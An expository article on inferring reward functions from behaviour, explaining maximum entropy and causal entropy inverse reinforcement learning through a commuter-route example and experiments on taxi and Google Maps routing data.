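# Comparing Trajectories and Policies with Inferred Rewards

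## Trajectories, policies and rewards inferred from behaviour

An inferred reward function is an estimate of what a person wants that an algorithm derives from their behaviour or stated preferences. It assigns a number to each action in each situation. Adding up these numbers along a course of action gives a score, and comparing the scores of two courses indicates which one the person would prefer and by how much. For instance, an analyst can use a record of someone's drives to work to estimate whether they would pay a toll to save ten minutes, even on a road they have never used.

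Inferring rewards from behaviour is an idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. A designer usually writes the reward by hand, which is difficult. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, and the nuisance of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted they could say with any confidence how much weight to give each factor. It seemed easier to show a machine how to drive and let it infer the weights. Most research since then has used the inferred reward to make a machine act well. Using it to rank courses of action, including ones that nobody would choose, is a stricter test, because a person's behaviour usually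 fits many different rewards, and these can disagree about everything except the best option.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the person can be in, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and a table of probabilities for which state comes next when the person takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 states, which are road segments, and 900,000 actions, which are moves at intersections. Penalties stop at the destination.

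A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions, such as Tuesday's drive from home to work. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Some authors make later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t, with γ below 1. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses this discounted sum, while authors who fix the number of steps in advance often use the undiscounted sum. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Since both the rule and the traffic may involve chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, and its expected return is the average return over them.

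A commuter has three routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes and costs 3 euros in tolls, route B takes 30 minutes and is free, and route C takes 25 minutes and costs 2 euros. Suppose the commuter cares only about time and money, so that the reward is −w1 per minute and −w2 per euro. The returns are then −20w1 − 3w2 for A, −30w1 for B and −25w1 − 2w2 for C. An algorithm would have to infer the weights w1 and w2. If w1 is set to 1, the returns are measured in minutes. A commuter with w2 = 2 then values a euro as much as two minutes of driving, and one with w2 = 3 is more careful with money.

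| Route | Minutes | Tolls (euros) | Return if w1 = 1, w2 = 2 | Return if w1 = 1, w2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | −26 | −29 |
| B | 30 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| C | 25 | 2 | −29 | −31 |

A ranks first both times, but the order of B and C changes. C is five minutes faster than B but has a two-euro toll. At two minutes per euro, the toll is equivalent to four minutes, so C ranks above B, but at three minutes per euro it is equivalent to six, so B ranks above C.

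### Scores as inner products

Returns and expected returns are both inner products, which means they are calculated by multiplying two columns of numbers line by line and adding the products. Each line stands for one combination of time step, state and action. For a given trajectory, the first column has a 1 for each combination that occurs in it and a 0 for the rest, and the second column has the reward for each combination. The inner product is the trajectory's return because the zeros remove the rewards for combinations that did not occur.

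For a policy, probabilities replace the ones and zeros. The policy's visitation distribution d gives, for each step h, state s and action a, the probability that the person is in s at step h and takes a there. Multiplying these probabilities by the rewards and adding over all states and actions gives the expected reward at step h. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so adding over the steps gives the expected return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out both scores in this form. In slightly simplified notation, with G for the return of a trajectory ω, J for the expected return of a policy π, r for the reward and angle brackets for the inner product:

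G(ω; r) = ⟨d(ω), r⟩

J(π; r) = ⟨d(π), r⟩

Subtracting the score of one policy from that of another then gives

J(π1; r) − J(π2; r) = ⟨d(π1) − d(π2), r⟩

Comparing two policies therefore means applying the reward to the difference between their vectors. Where the policies do the same things equally often, that difference is zero, so errors in the reward can affect the comparison only where the policies differ. For example, if every route begins on the commuter's own street, a badly wrong reward for that street does not affect the comparison.

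These vectors are very long for any real road network. Abbeel and Ng, like Ziebart and colleagues, shorten them by describing each state with a few features and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A trajectory then reduces to its feature counts and a policy to its average feature counts, and the score is the inner product of counts and weights. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 counts, including the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The commuter example needs only minutes and euros, so route A is (20, 3). A commuter who tosses a coin every morning to choose between A and C averages 22.5 minutes and 2.5 euros. Compared with always taking B, tossing the coin saves 7.5 minutes and costs 2.5 euros more, so the scores differ by 7.5w1 − 2.5w2. With w1 = 1, the coin policy scores 2.5 higher if w2 = 2, and the two policies score the same if w2 =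 3.

The expected return is an average, so it doesn't show how much returns vary. A free road that takes 10 minutes on half the days and 50 on the others scores the same as B's steady 30. The visitation distribution depends on the environment as well as the policy, so roadworks can change a policy's score even when the policy and the commuter's wishes stay the same.

### Demonstrations and preferences

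Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories or a complete policy, and produces a reward that would explain them. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out which reward a natural system optimises. They also characterised the large set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, this set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere. That reward gives every trajectory the same score, so it fits any demonstrations perfectly but cannot be used to rank trajectories.

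Ng and Russell proposed picking, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward but adds no evidence. If the commuter always takes the best route and drives A every day, those drives fit w2 = 2 and w2 = 3 equally well, so any rule for choosing between the two weights decides the order of B and C without evidence from the drives. Better algorithms have not removed this difficulty. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several rewards may lead to the same optimal policy.

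Pairwise preferences are the other main source of data. A person chooses between two trajectories, and the algorithm fits a reward that tends to give the chosen trajectories higher returns. Developers train language models with reward models, which are rewards learned from such choices. People are not perfectly consistent, so algorithms usually assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing trajectory ω1 over ω2 is e^G(ω1) / (e^G(ω1) + e^G(ω2)). For the commuter with w2 = 2, the returns of C and B differ by 1, and the model gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing C. With w2 = 3, the chance is 27 per cent. A few dozen choices between B and C would very probably distinguish the two commuters, which no number of optimal drives along A can do.

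Inferring a person's reward from demonstrations or preferences requires an assumption about how that reward leads to what the person does. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives this as the reason mistaken assumptions are a central worry for IRL. An analyst might assume, for example, that people act optimally or that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, and applying the wrong assumption to good data will lead the analyst to infer the wrong reward.

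### Imitating, planning and comparing

How good an inferred reward has to be depends on its use. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define a separate loss for each use. The loss measures how badly the task went under the target reward, the unknown function that represents what the person wants.

Imitation aims to match the expected return of an expert's policy, and the loss is the distance between the imitator's expected return and the expert's. It can succeed even when the inferred reward is wrong, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Each round, the algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy in its collection by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below a small number ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has average feature counts within ε of the expert's. Since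 a policy's score is the inner product of its feature counts and the weights, the mixture scores within ε of the expert for every weight vector of length 1 or less, and by assumption the expert's true weights are among these. The guessed weights serve only to generate the policies, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the method does not necessarily recover the true reward.

Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected return, perhaps in an environment without demonstrations. The loss is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best achievable return. The inferred reward matters here, but only through the policy it ranks highest. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known case in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

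Comparing two given trajectories or policies means estimating the difference between their returns. The loss is the distance between the estimated difference and the true one. Suppose the commuter's real weights are 1 and 2 and an algorithm has inferred 1 and 3. An imitator who copies the commuter's drives and a planner who maximises the inferred reward both take A and lose nothing. But someone who uses the inferred reward to compare B with C will conclude that B is better by 1 when C is actually better by 1, so the loss is 2.

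Planning uses only the comparisons that involve the best option. Ten routes form 45 pairs, nine of which include the best route, so planning with a reward that gets only the other 36 backwards still finds the best route. A reward that orders all the policies correctly also identifies the best one. Measuring the gaps between options requires more than ordering them correctly. Both sets of weights put A ahead of C, but by the equivalent of 3 minutes in one case and 2 in the other, and that difference could matter to a council considering how much closing A would hurt commuters. Single comparisons can still be easy, since a route that is both slower and more expensive than another ranks below it whatever the weights.

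The order of inferior options matters in practice because they are inferior only while the better one is available. If route A closes, the planner with the inferred weights sends the commuter down B, which is a bad recommendation even though the same reward had worked perfectly until then. Some uses of inferred rewards involve no planning. AIhub points out that the general reasons for eliciting people's preferences, such as informing public policy or developing better products, also apply to IRL. In those uses, the available alternatives may all be second-best.

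The usual ways of checking an inferred reward don't help much with this. Arora and Doshi reject the direct distance between the inferred and true rewards, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it changes that distance but not the optimal policy. They also reject simple agreement between policies, since a difference in a single state may ruin the whole task. They settle on inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the true policy and the policy learned from the inferred reward. In the commuter example, this error is zero even though B and C are still in the wrong order.

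Comparing trajectories and policies has only recently been named as a distinct use of inferred rewards. In the first version of *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (January 2025), Lazzati and Metelli list comparing their performance alongside planning, and in the later version they remark that such problems have received limited attention. They cite Zhao and colleagues for policies and Ziebart and colleagues for trajectories, although neither paper aimed to rank them in quite this sense. Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure how well an algorithm recovers rewards, so they ask how far a fixed policy's value differs under two rewards, whereas a ranking compares two policies under the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict drivers' routes and recommend routes, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They needed a score for a whole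 path and a link from scores to behaviour, which their maximum entropy model supplied by making higher-scoring paths exponentially more likely.

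## Scoring trajectories with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers differences in return from how often a person takes each trajectory. It suits people whose behaviour varies, whereas methods that assume optimal behaviour handle them badly. Suppose the commuter takes route A on 70 per cent of days, B on 20 per cent and C on 10 per cent. All three routes are optimal only if every weight is zero, which makes the reward useless. Ziebart and colleagues found the same problem with maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a reward under which the observed route beats every alternative by a margin. Often no such reward exists, because real drivers are imperfect and respond to factors missing from the map.

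### From feature counts to probabilities

The method keeps the weighted sum of feature counts from the first section: G(ω) = θ · f(ω), where f(ω) holds the counts of trajectory ω and θ holds the weights, (−w1, −w2) for the commuter. Over many days the commuter averages 22.5 minutes and 2.30 euros. Ziebart and colleagues look for a probability distribution over trajectories that has the same averages:

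Σ P(ω) f(ω) = f̃

Here f̃ stands for the observed averages. As in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, any distribution that meets this condition matches the person's expected return, whatever the weights are, but many distributions meet it. If the analyst had recorded only the minutes, all four rows of this table would meet the condition.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
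| Only A and B | 75% | 25% | 0% | 22.5 | 0.56 |
| Only A and C | 50% | 0% | 50% | 22.5 | 0.69 |
| What the commuter does | 70% | 20% | 10% | 22.5 | 0.80 |
| Highest entropy | 61.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 22.5 | 0.90 |

Entropy, −Σ P(ω) ln P(ω), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one route is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, following a principle that Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the averages.

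The last row shows how much the probabilities depend on the choice of features. Without the tolls, the method gives C more than twice the probability of B, although the commuter takes B twice as often as C. Once the analyst adds the average toll, the two averages determine all three probabilities, and the method returns 70, 20 and 10 percent. A city has far more paths than features, so the feature averages can't determine most of the probabilities, and the method uses the entropy principle to choose them.

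To maximise entropy under these conditions, attach a multiplier to each required average, add one more multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each P(ω) to zero:

−ln P(ω) − 1 + θ · f(ω) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ω) gives the central formula of the method:

P(ω) = e^G(ω) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^G(ω) over all trajectories

The multipliers θ were introduced to match averages. Interpreting them as the person's reward weights adds an assumption about behaviour, namely that people choose trajectories with equal returns equally often and those with higher returns exponentially more often.

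### Reading returns from frequencies

Z is the same for every trajectory between the same two places. Dividing one probability by another removes it, and taking logarithms leaves

ln (P(ω1) / P(ω2)) = G(ω1) − G(ω2)

The difference in return between two trajectories is therefore the logarithm of how many times more often the person takes one than the other. If the analyst looks only at days when the commuter took one of two particular routes, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model for pairwise choices.

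The commuter takes B twice as often as C, so B beats C by ln 2, about 0.69. A is 3.5 times as frequent as B, so A beats B by ln 3.5, about 1.25. Writing both differences in terms of minutes and euros gives two equations:

10w1 − 3w2 = ln 3.5

−5w1 + 2w2 = ln 2

The solution is w1 ≈ 0.917 and w2 ≈ 2.639, so the commuter values a euro at about 2.9 minutes. Dividing the gaps in return by w1 converts them to time, so A beats B by the equivalent of 82 seconds, and B beats C by 45. The occasional drives along B and C determine this order, which daily drives along A left undetermined. The weights also give returns for routes that the commuter has never driven. For example, a 28-minute route with a one-euro toll would have a return of −28.3, just below C's −28.2.

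The size of these gaps depends on how much random variation there is in the commuter's choices. A more consistent commuter might take A on 90.7 per cent of days, B on 7.4 and C on 1.9. Both weights and every gap then double, but this commuter still values a euro at 2.9 minutes. An analyst cannot tell from the frequencies whether the second commuter cares twice as much about the differences between the options or just makes fewer careless choices. The analyst can compare the two commuters' exchange rates between time and money, but a gap between B and C of 1.39 for the second commuter and 0.69 for the first is no evidence that the second would lose more by taking C instead of B.

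The method cannot determine the weights when the commuter's choices don't vary. If the commuter takes A every day, any weights that put A first fit better the more the analyst scales them up, so no finite weights fit best. The weights (1, 2) and (1, 3) from the first section, multiplied by ten, both give A a probability above 99.99 per cent, yet they still differ on how B compares with C.

Economists derive the same probabilities from a different model. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the later causal version of maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to an estimation method that John Rust developed in the 1980s. In Rust's model, each action carries a random "shock" that the person knows about and the analyst doesn't, and the person always picks the best action once the shock is included. For example, the commuter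 might need to stop at a bakery on route C. The unit of the score is then the typical size of these shocks. If the commuter has good reasons for unusual choices, the gap between B and C means only that B is better on average, and C was the better route on the day of the bakery stop.

Rare choices also make the gap estimates imprecise. In 100 days the commuter would take B about 20 times and C about 10 times, and a standard 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.07 to 1.45, so a tie is still just within the range. With 1,000 days the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.93. Features can improve the estimates, because in a real network the drives along many other roads also provide information about the weights for time and money.

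### Fitting the weights on a road network

Two equations were enough for three routes. For a whole city, Ziebart and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of ln P(ω) over the observed trips. Its gradient, per trip, has a simple form:

gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ω) f(ω)

The gradient is the observed average counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. With starting weights of w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, the formula predicts that the commuter chooses A on 94 per cent of days and spends an average of 20.4 minutes and 2.90 euros. The commuter actually spends more time and less money, so the next step lowers w1 and raises w2. In a deterministic environment, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so the steps lead to the best-fitting weights, where the gradient is zero and the predicted averages match the observed ones.

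The second term of the gradient is a sum over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with path length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by rewriting the sum as Σ D(s) f(s), where D(s) is the expected number of visits to road segment s. They compute D(s) in two passes over the network.

The backward pass starts at the destination. For each segment s it computes Z(s), the sum of e^G over all the ways of continuing from there:

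Z(s, a) = e^r(s) Z(s′), where s′ is the segment that action a leads to

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), over the actions a available in s

P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s)

The forward pass starts at home with probability 1, splits that probability at every junction according to P(a | s), and adds up the probability that reaches each segment.

Suppose routes B and C share a road from the commuter's home to a junction, while route A is separate from the start. The values of e^G for A, B and C are in the ratio 7:2:1. The backward pass adds the values for B and C at the junction to get 3, then adds the value for A at home to get 10. The forward pass then assigns 7/10 of the probability to A and 3/10 to the shared road, and at the junction 2/3 of that share goes to B and 1/3 to C. This gives the same probabilities as before, 70, 20 and 10 per cent, without listing every complete path.

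### Why single turns give the wrong scores

Earlier probabilistic methods, such as Bayesian IRL, modelled each turn separately. In these action-based models, the probability of a turn depends on the return of the best route that begins with it. At the commuter's home, they compare A with the better of B and C, in the ratio 7 to 2, whereas the path-based model compares A with B and C together, in the ratio 7 to 3.

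Ziebart and colleagues argue that this change distorts the scores of paths. In their example, three paths with equal returns connect two points, and two of them share their first stretch. The path-based model gives each path a third of the probability, while the action-based model gives the separate path 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. These percentages change when the paths are travelled in reverse, because the paths then divide at the other end. Researchers who work on sequence models call this problem label bias. The action-based model divides probability separately at each branching point, so paths in heavily branching parts of the network get too little, and the path with the highest return may not be the most probable.

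The two models can therefore produce different gaps from the same data. For the commuter's frequencies of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the action-based model puts A ahead of B by ln(7/3), or 0.85, while the path-based model gives a gap of 1.25. If the frequencies were 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the path-based model would still rank A first, but the action-based model would rank B first.

Label bias is an error only if people compare whole paths. If B and C differed by a single side street, a commuter might well choose first between A and "the other way", and the action-based model would then be more accurate.

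### The Pittsburgh taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on their taxi data, which covered more than 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. They matched the GPS traces to roads and divided them into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30 per cent that were too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. They assumed that the weights don't depend on the destination, so they could learn one set from trips all over the city. To save time and limit loops, they compared each observed path only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

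The simplest baseline was the fastest route according to road speeds. The others were maximum margin planning and an action-based model, which was tested using both its most likely path and the highest-reward path under its learned weights.

| Model | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
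| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantages were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The improvement over the fastest route is large, at nearly ten percentage points on the 90 per cent measure. Over the better action-based version it is only about two points. The gap in log probability is more striking: a difference of 1.06 means that the maximum entropy model gave a typical trip almost three times the probability. (The paper's text describes this column as covering the training trips, and its table caption as covering the withheld ones.)

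The two distance measures test only whether the top-scoring path resembles the driver's. Log probability depends on the scores of all the competing paths, so it tests the size of the gaps between scores more directly. But drivers mostly take good routes, and a model can do well on their trips while ranking the routes they avoid in the wrong order. The drivers were not asked to compare two routes, so the experiment doesn't directly check the ranking.

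Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned costs to seconds, a unit people can judge, by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment, for example, added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds, which penalised paths made up of many short roads.

### Uncertain travel times

In the Pittsburgh model a given turn always led to the same road. Where chance plays a part, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying the earlier formula by the probability of each transition:

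P(ω) ≈ (e^G(ω) / Z) × the product of P(s′ | s, a) along ω

They arrived at this by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour and that Z stays the same however chance events turn out. The result badly misjudges risk. Take the free road from the first section that needs 10 minutes on half the days and 50 on the others, and call it R. The commuter learns which kind of day it is only after setting out. Under the formula, R's appeal depends on the average of e^G over good and bad days. With w1 = 0.917, this is

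ln(½e^−9.2 + ½e^−45.9) ≈ −9.9

which is the return of a guaranteed drive of just under 11 minutes. The bad days hardly count. Since A's return is −26.3, the formula predicts that the commuter will take R practically every day, although R averages 30 minutes, exactly as long as B.

The formula is more misleading when an analyst uses it to infer weights from choices. If a commuter took R and B equally often, the formula could reproduce this only with w1 = 0, so the analyst would conclude that the commuter doesn't care about time.

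The formula in effect lets the driver influence the traffic. Fast days on R have much higher returns than slow days, so the formula assigns them nearly all of R's probability, even though fast and slow days are equally likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this fault as "bonus entropy". Randomness in the environment adds to the entropy of the trajectories, so maximising the total favours policies that reach unpredictable states. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the total into the entropy of the environment's transitions and the entropy of the person's actions, and recommends maximising only the entropy of the actions when the transitions are random.

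This action part is the causal entropy. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, his doctoral thesis, developed it for settings where people learn relevant facts as they go along. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derive the resulting algorithm. Each action may depend on what the person has seen so far, but not on events still to come. Among the policies that match the observed feature averages, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which has this form:

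Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a), over the actions a available in s

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) replaces ln Z(s) in the backward pass. The new recursion averages V over the possible next states, whereas the 2008 recursion averaged Z. R now scores ½(−9.2) + ½(−45.9), or −27.5, the same as B, so the commuter takes R and B equally often. This assumes that people care only about the average return. Replacing the logarithm of the sum in the second line with the maximum gives the standard method for computing an optimal policy. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the causal model is identical to the 2008 model in deterministic environments.

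Ziebart and colleagues also prove in the 2010 paper that the causal model minimises the worst-case prediction loss among models that use only information available at the time. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect hovering flights as demonstrations. The controller optimal for the inferred costs did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no costs made such flights optimal.

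For comparing individual trajectories, the log-ratio rule needs a correction when chance plays a part. Adding up ln P(a | s) along a trajectory ω, using the equations above, gives

Σ ln P(a | s) = G(ω) − V(start) − luck(ω)

where luck(ω) is the sum of V(s′) minus its expected value over all the transitions. On a fast day on R the return is high, but luck accounts for all of the excess over the average. The commuter made the same choice on the slow day, with the same probability. An analyst who wants to compare two such days should score them with the inferred reward and not read the difference from how often they occur. Frequencies of actions in the same state still reveal the difference in Q, which is what the person could know when choosing.

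*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal principle to very large populations in which each member responds to the crowd as a whole, as commuters do when their own routes cause the congestion. It selects the policy with the highest causal entropy per step among those that match the expert's long-run feature averages. Scores in this setting are also long-run averages, which no finite stretch of driving can change, so they can rank policies but can't compare two individual drives.

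### Checking the 2008 algorithm

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives the original formula a proper derivation for environments with random transitions. It shows that, among all distributions with the right feature averages, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution that the environment's transition probabilities alone would produce. Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This derivation needs no approximation, but the formula still treats R as an 11-minute road.

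They also found that the published algorithm does not compute the state visits that the formula implies, and the original authors confirmed this. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. There the forward pass visits all states equally often, whatever the reward, while the formula implies extra visits to rewarding states. An agent in this environment would in fact visit all states equally often, because its actions don't affect which state comes next. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm and the formula disagree, but not that the formula describes behaviour better.

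An exact algorithm for the formula nevertheless did much better when Snoswell and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, a task of crossing a slippery four-by-four grid. Over 50 runs with 50 demonstrations each, its inverse learning error averaged 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the version that Ziebart and colleagues revised in 2010. It also gave the demonstrations a far higher log-likelihood, −133 compared with −336 and −365 respectively. The test did not include maximum causal entropy, so it can't show whether it is better to repair the algorithm or to replace the formula.

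The formula's treatment of luck still seems to matter. Even the best policy crosses the ice in only about 82 per cent of attempts, and when Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations, the error fell to zero. Without the failures, the demonstrations look as if luck on the ice favoured the walker, which is roughly what the formula describes.

They then repeated the taxi experiment in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments with 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. On the share of distance matched, the 2008 algorithm scored about a tenth as high as choosing the shortest path. This is hard to reconcile with the 79 per cent in Pittsburgh. A likely reason is that the Pittsburgh experiment was restricted to reasonably good paths, which would have limited the harm from errors elsewhere in the network.

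### Ranking routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, on a road network with about 200 million states. It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The system stores an inferred reward for every road segment and offers the path with the highest return, which under maximum entropy is also the most likely path.

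Their own method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), sums over all the ways of continuing for the first H steps, as path-based models do, and assumes the best route after that, as action-based models do. It is the action-based model when H = 1 and maximum entropy when H has no limit. They also tested rewards ranging in complexity from a weighted sum of road features to a neural network plus a separate adjustment for every road segment. The table gives the percentage of trips in nine metropolitan areas on which the top-scoring route matched the driver's exactly.

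| Method | Cars, simple reward | Cars, complex reward | Two-wheelers, simple reward | Two-wheelers, complex reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | – | 45.1 | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | – | 44.8 | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| Action-based | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 |

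These figures show little sign of label bias. The action-based model matches maximum entropy for cars and is slightly ahead for two-wheelers. With the simple reward, it also gave drivers' actual routes a higher probability than maximum entropy did, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. With the complex reward, maximum entropy gave the actual routes a higher probability for cars but a lower one for two-wheelers. The choice of reward matters much more than the choice of model, adding five or six percentage points to either. RHIP's lead over the next-best method is tiny, with p-values of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

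RHIP has practical advantages, though. With H = 10 it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may consider all the paths nearby and rely on approximations further ahead. RHIP also avoids a weakness of maximum entropy that caused large jumps in the training loss. Z is a sum over every possible path, including those that circle the block any number of times. If segment costs get too close to zero, the number of longer paths grows faster than each one's contribution to the sum shrinks, and Z becomes infinite. The paths then have no probabilities, although each still has a finite return.

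Worldwide, RHIP matched 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for the fastest route with penalties, a relative improvement of about 16 per cent. The demonstrations came from people with navigation switched on, so the app's suggestions presumably influenced some of the choices RHIP learned from. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewards won't reflect what users want, even after careful data cleaning.

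They also considered learning to rank only the five or so routes that the Maps service proposes. They rejected this because the driver's route is often not among them, in which case even a perfect ranking could not select it. Ranking those routes would have compared given trajectories directly, whereas the accuracy figures they report concern only the top-scoring route.

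## Scoring policies, and how much error a ranking tolerates

The taxi and Google Maps experiments mostly tested which route came first. Whether the rest of a ranking is right depends on how accurately the analyst has estimated the reward, and Zhao and colleagues provide most of the methods for checking this. They assume that the person acts optimally, so all that matters is which actions the person ever takes in each state, not how often. Many rewards fit such behaviour, so the method estimates all of them together and leaves the choice among them for later.

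### Building every reward that fits

Zhao and colleagues turn a result of Ng and Russell into a recipe, which they call a reward mapping. Pick any function V that gives a value to each state at each step, and any penalty, zero or more, for each action the person never takes. The recipe returns this reward:

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − penalty_h(s, a)

Here h is the step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The penalty is zero for actions the person takes.

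Adding the average value of the next state to both sides shows why the result always fits. An action the person takes is worth exactly V_h(s), and any other action is worth V_h(s) minus its penalty, so the person can't gain by deviating. V and the penalties can also be recovered from any reward that makes the person's policy optimal. V is the best return still available from each state, and each penalty is what the person would lose by taking that action once and then behaving optimally. With suitable limits on V and the penalties, the recipe produces every fitting reward between −1 and 1.

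Suppose the commuter makes a single choice at home and always takes route A. If V is zero at work, the recipe needs only three numbers.

| V at home | Penalty for B | Penalty for C | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −26 | 4 | 3 | −26 | −30 | −29 |
| −29 | 1 | 2 | −29 | −30 | −31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first two rows use the rewards that count a euro as two and three minutes. These rewards are in minutes and would need rescaling to fit the paper's limits. The third row comes from *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which points out that anyone who sees the person's actions can write down at least one reward that fits them, which gives 0 for what the person does and −1 for everything else. That reward is enough to imitate the commuter, but it ranks B and C as equal.

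When transitions are random, the recipe also needs their probabilities. The free road R takes 10 minutes on half the days and 50 on the others, and the commuter never uses it. V is −26 at home, −10 at the start of a clear day on R and −50 at the start of a jammed one, and the penalty is 4. V on R averages −30, so the reward for turning onto R is −26 + 30 − 4 = 0. The drive adds a reward of −10 or −50 with equal probability, so R's expected return is −30.

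Now suppose the analyst has only ten recorded trips on R, and three of them were clear. The estimated average is −38, not −30, and the same V and penalty give a reward of 8 for turning onto R. In real traffic R then scores 8 − 30 = −22, which puts it ahead of A. Three or fewer clear days in ten will happen about 17 per cent of the time. (Scoring R with the same ten trips would hide the mistake, since 8 − 38 is −30 again. It does harm once the analyst applies the reward to the real traffic.)

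### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Zhao and colleagues measure the error in a reward by its effect on the value of a policy. For a reward r, an estimate r̂ and a policy π, their distance is

d^π(r, r̂) = the maximum over steps h of E_π |V_h^π(s; r) − V_h^π(s; r̂)|

V_h^π(s; r) is the expected return under r from following π from state s at step h to the end. The average is over the states that π reaches at step h. There is only one such state at the first step, so the difference there is the error in the policy's expected return. If the distance is at most ε, the expected return is therefore off by at most ε.

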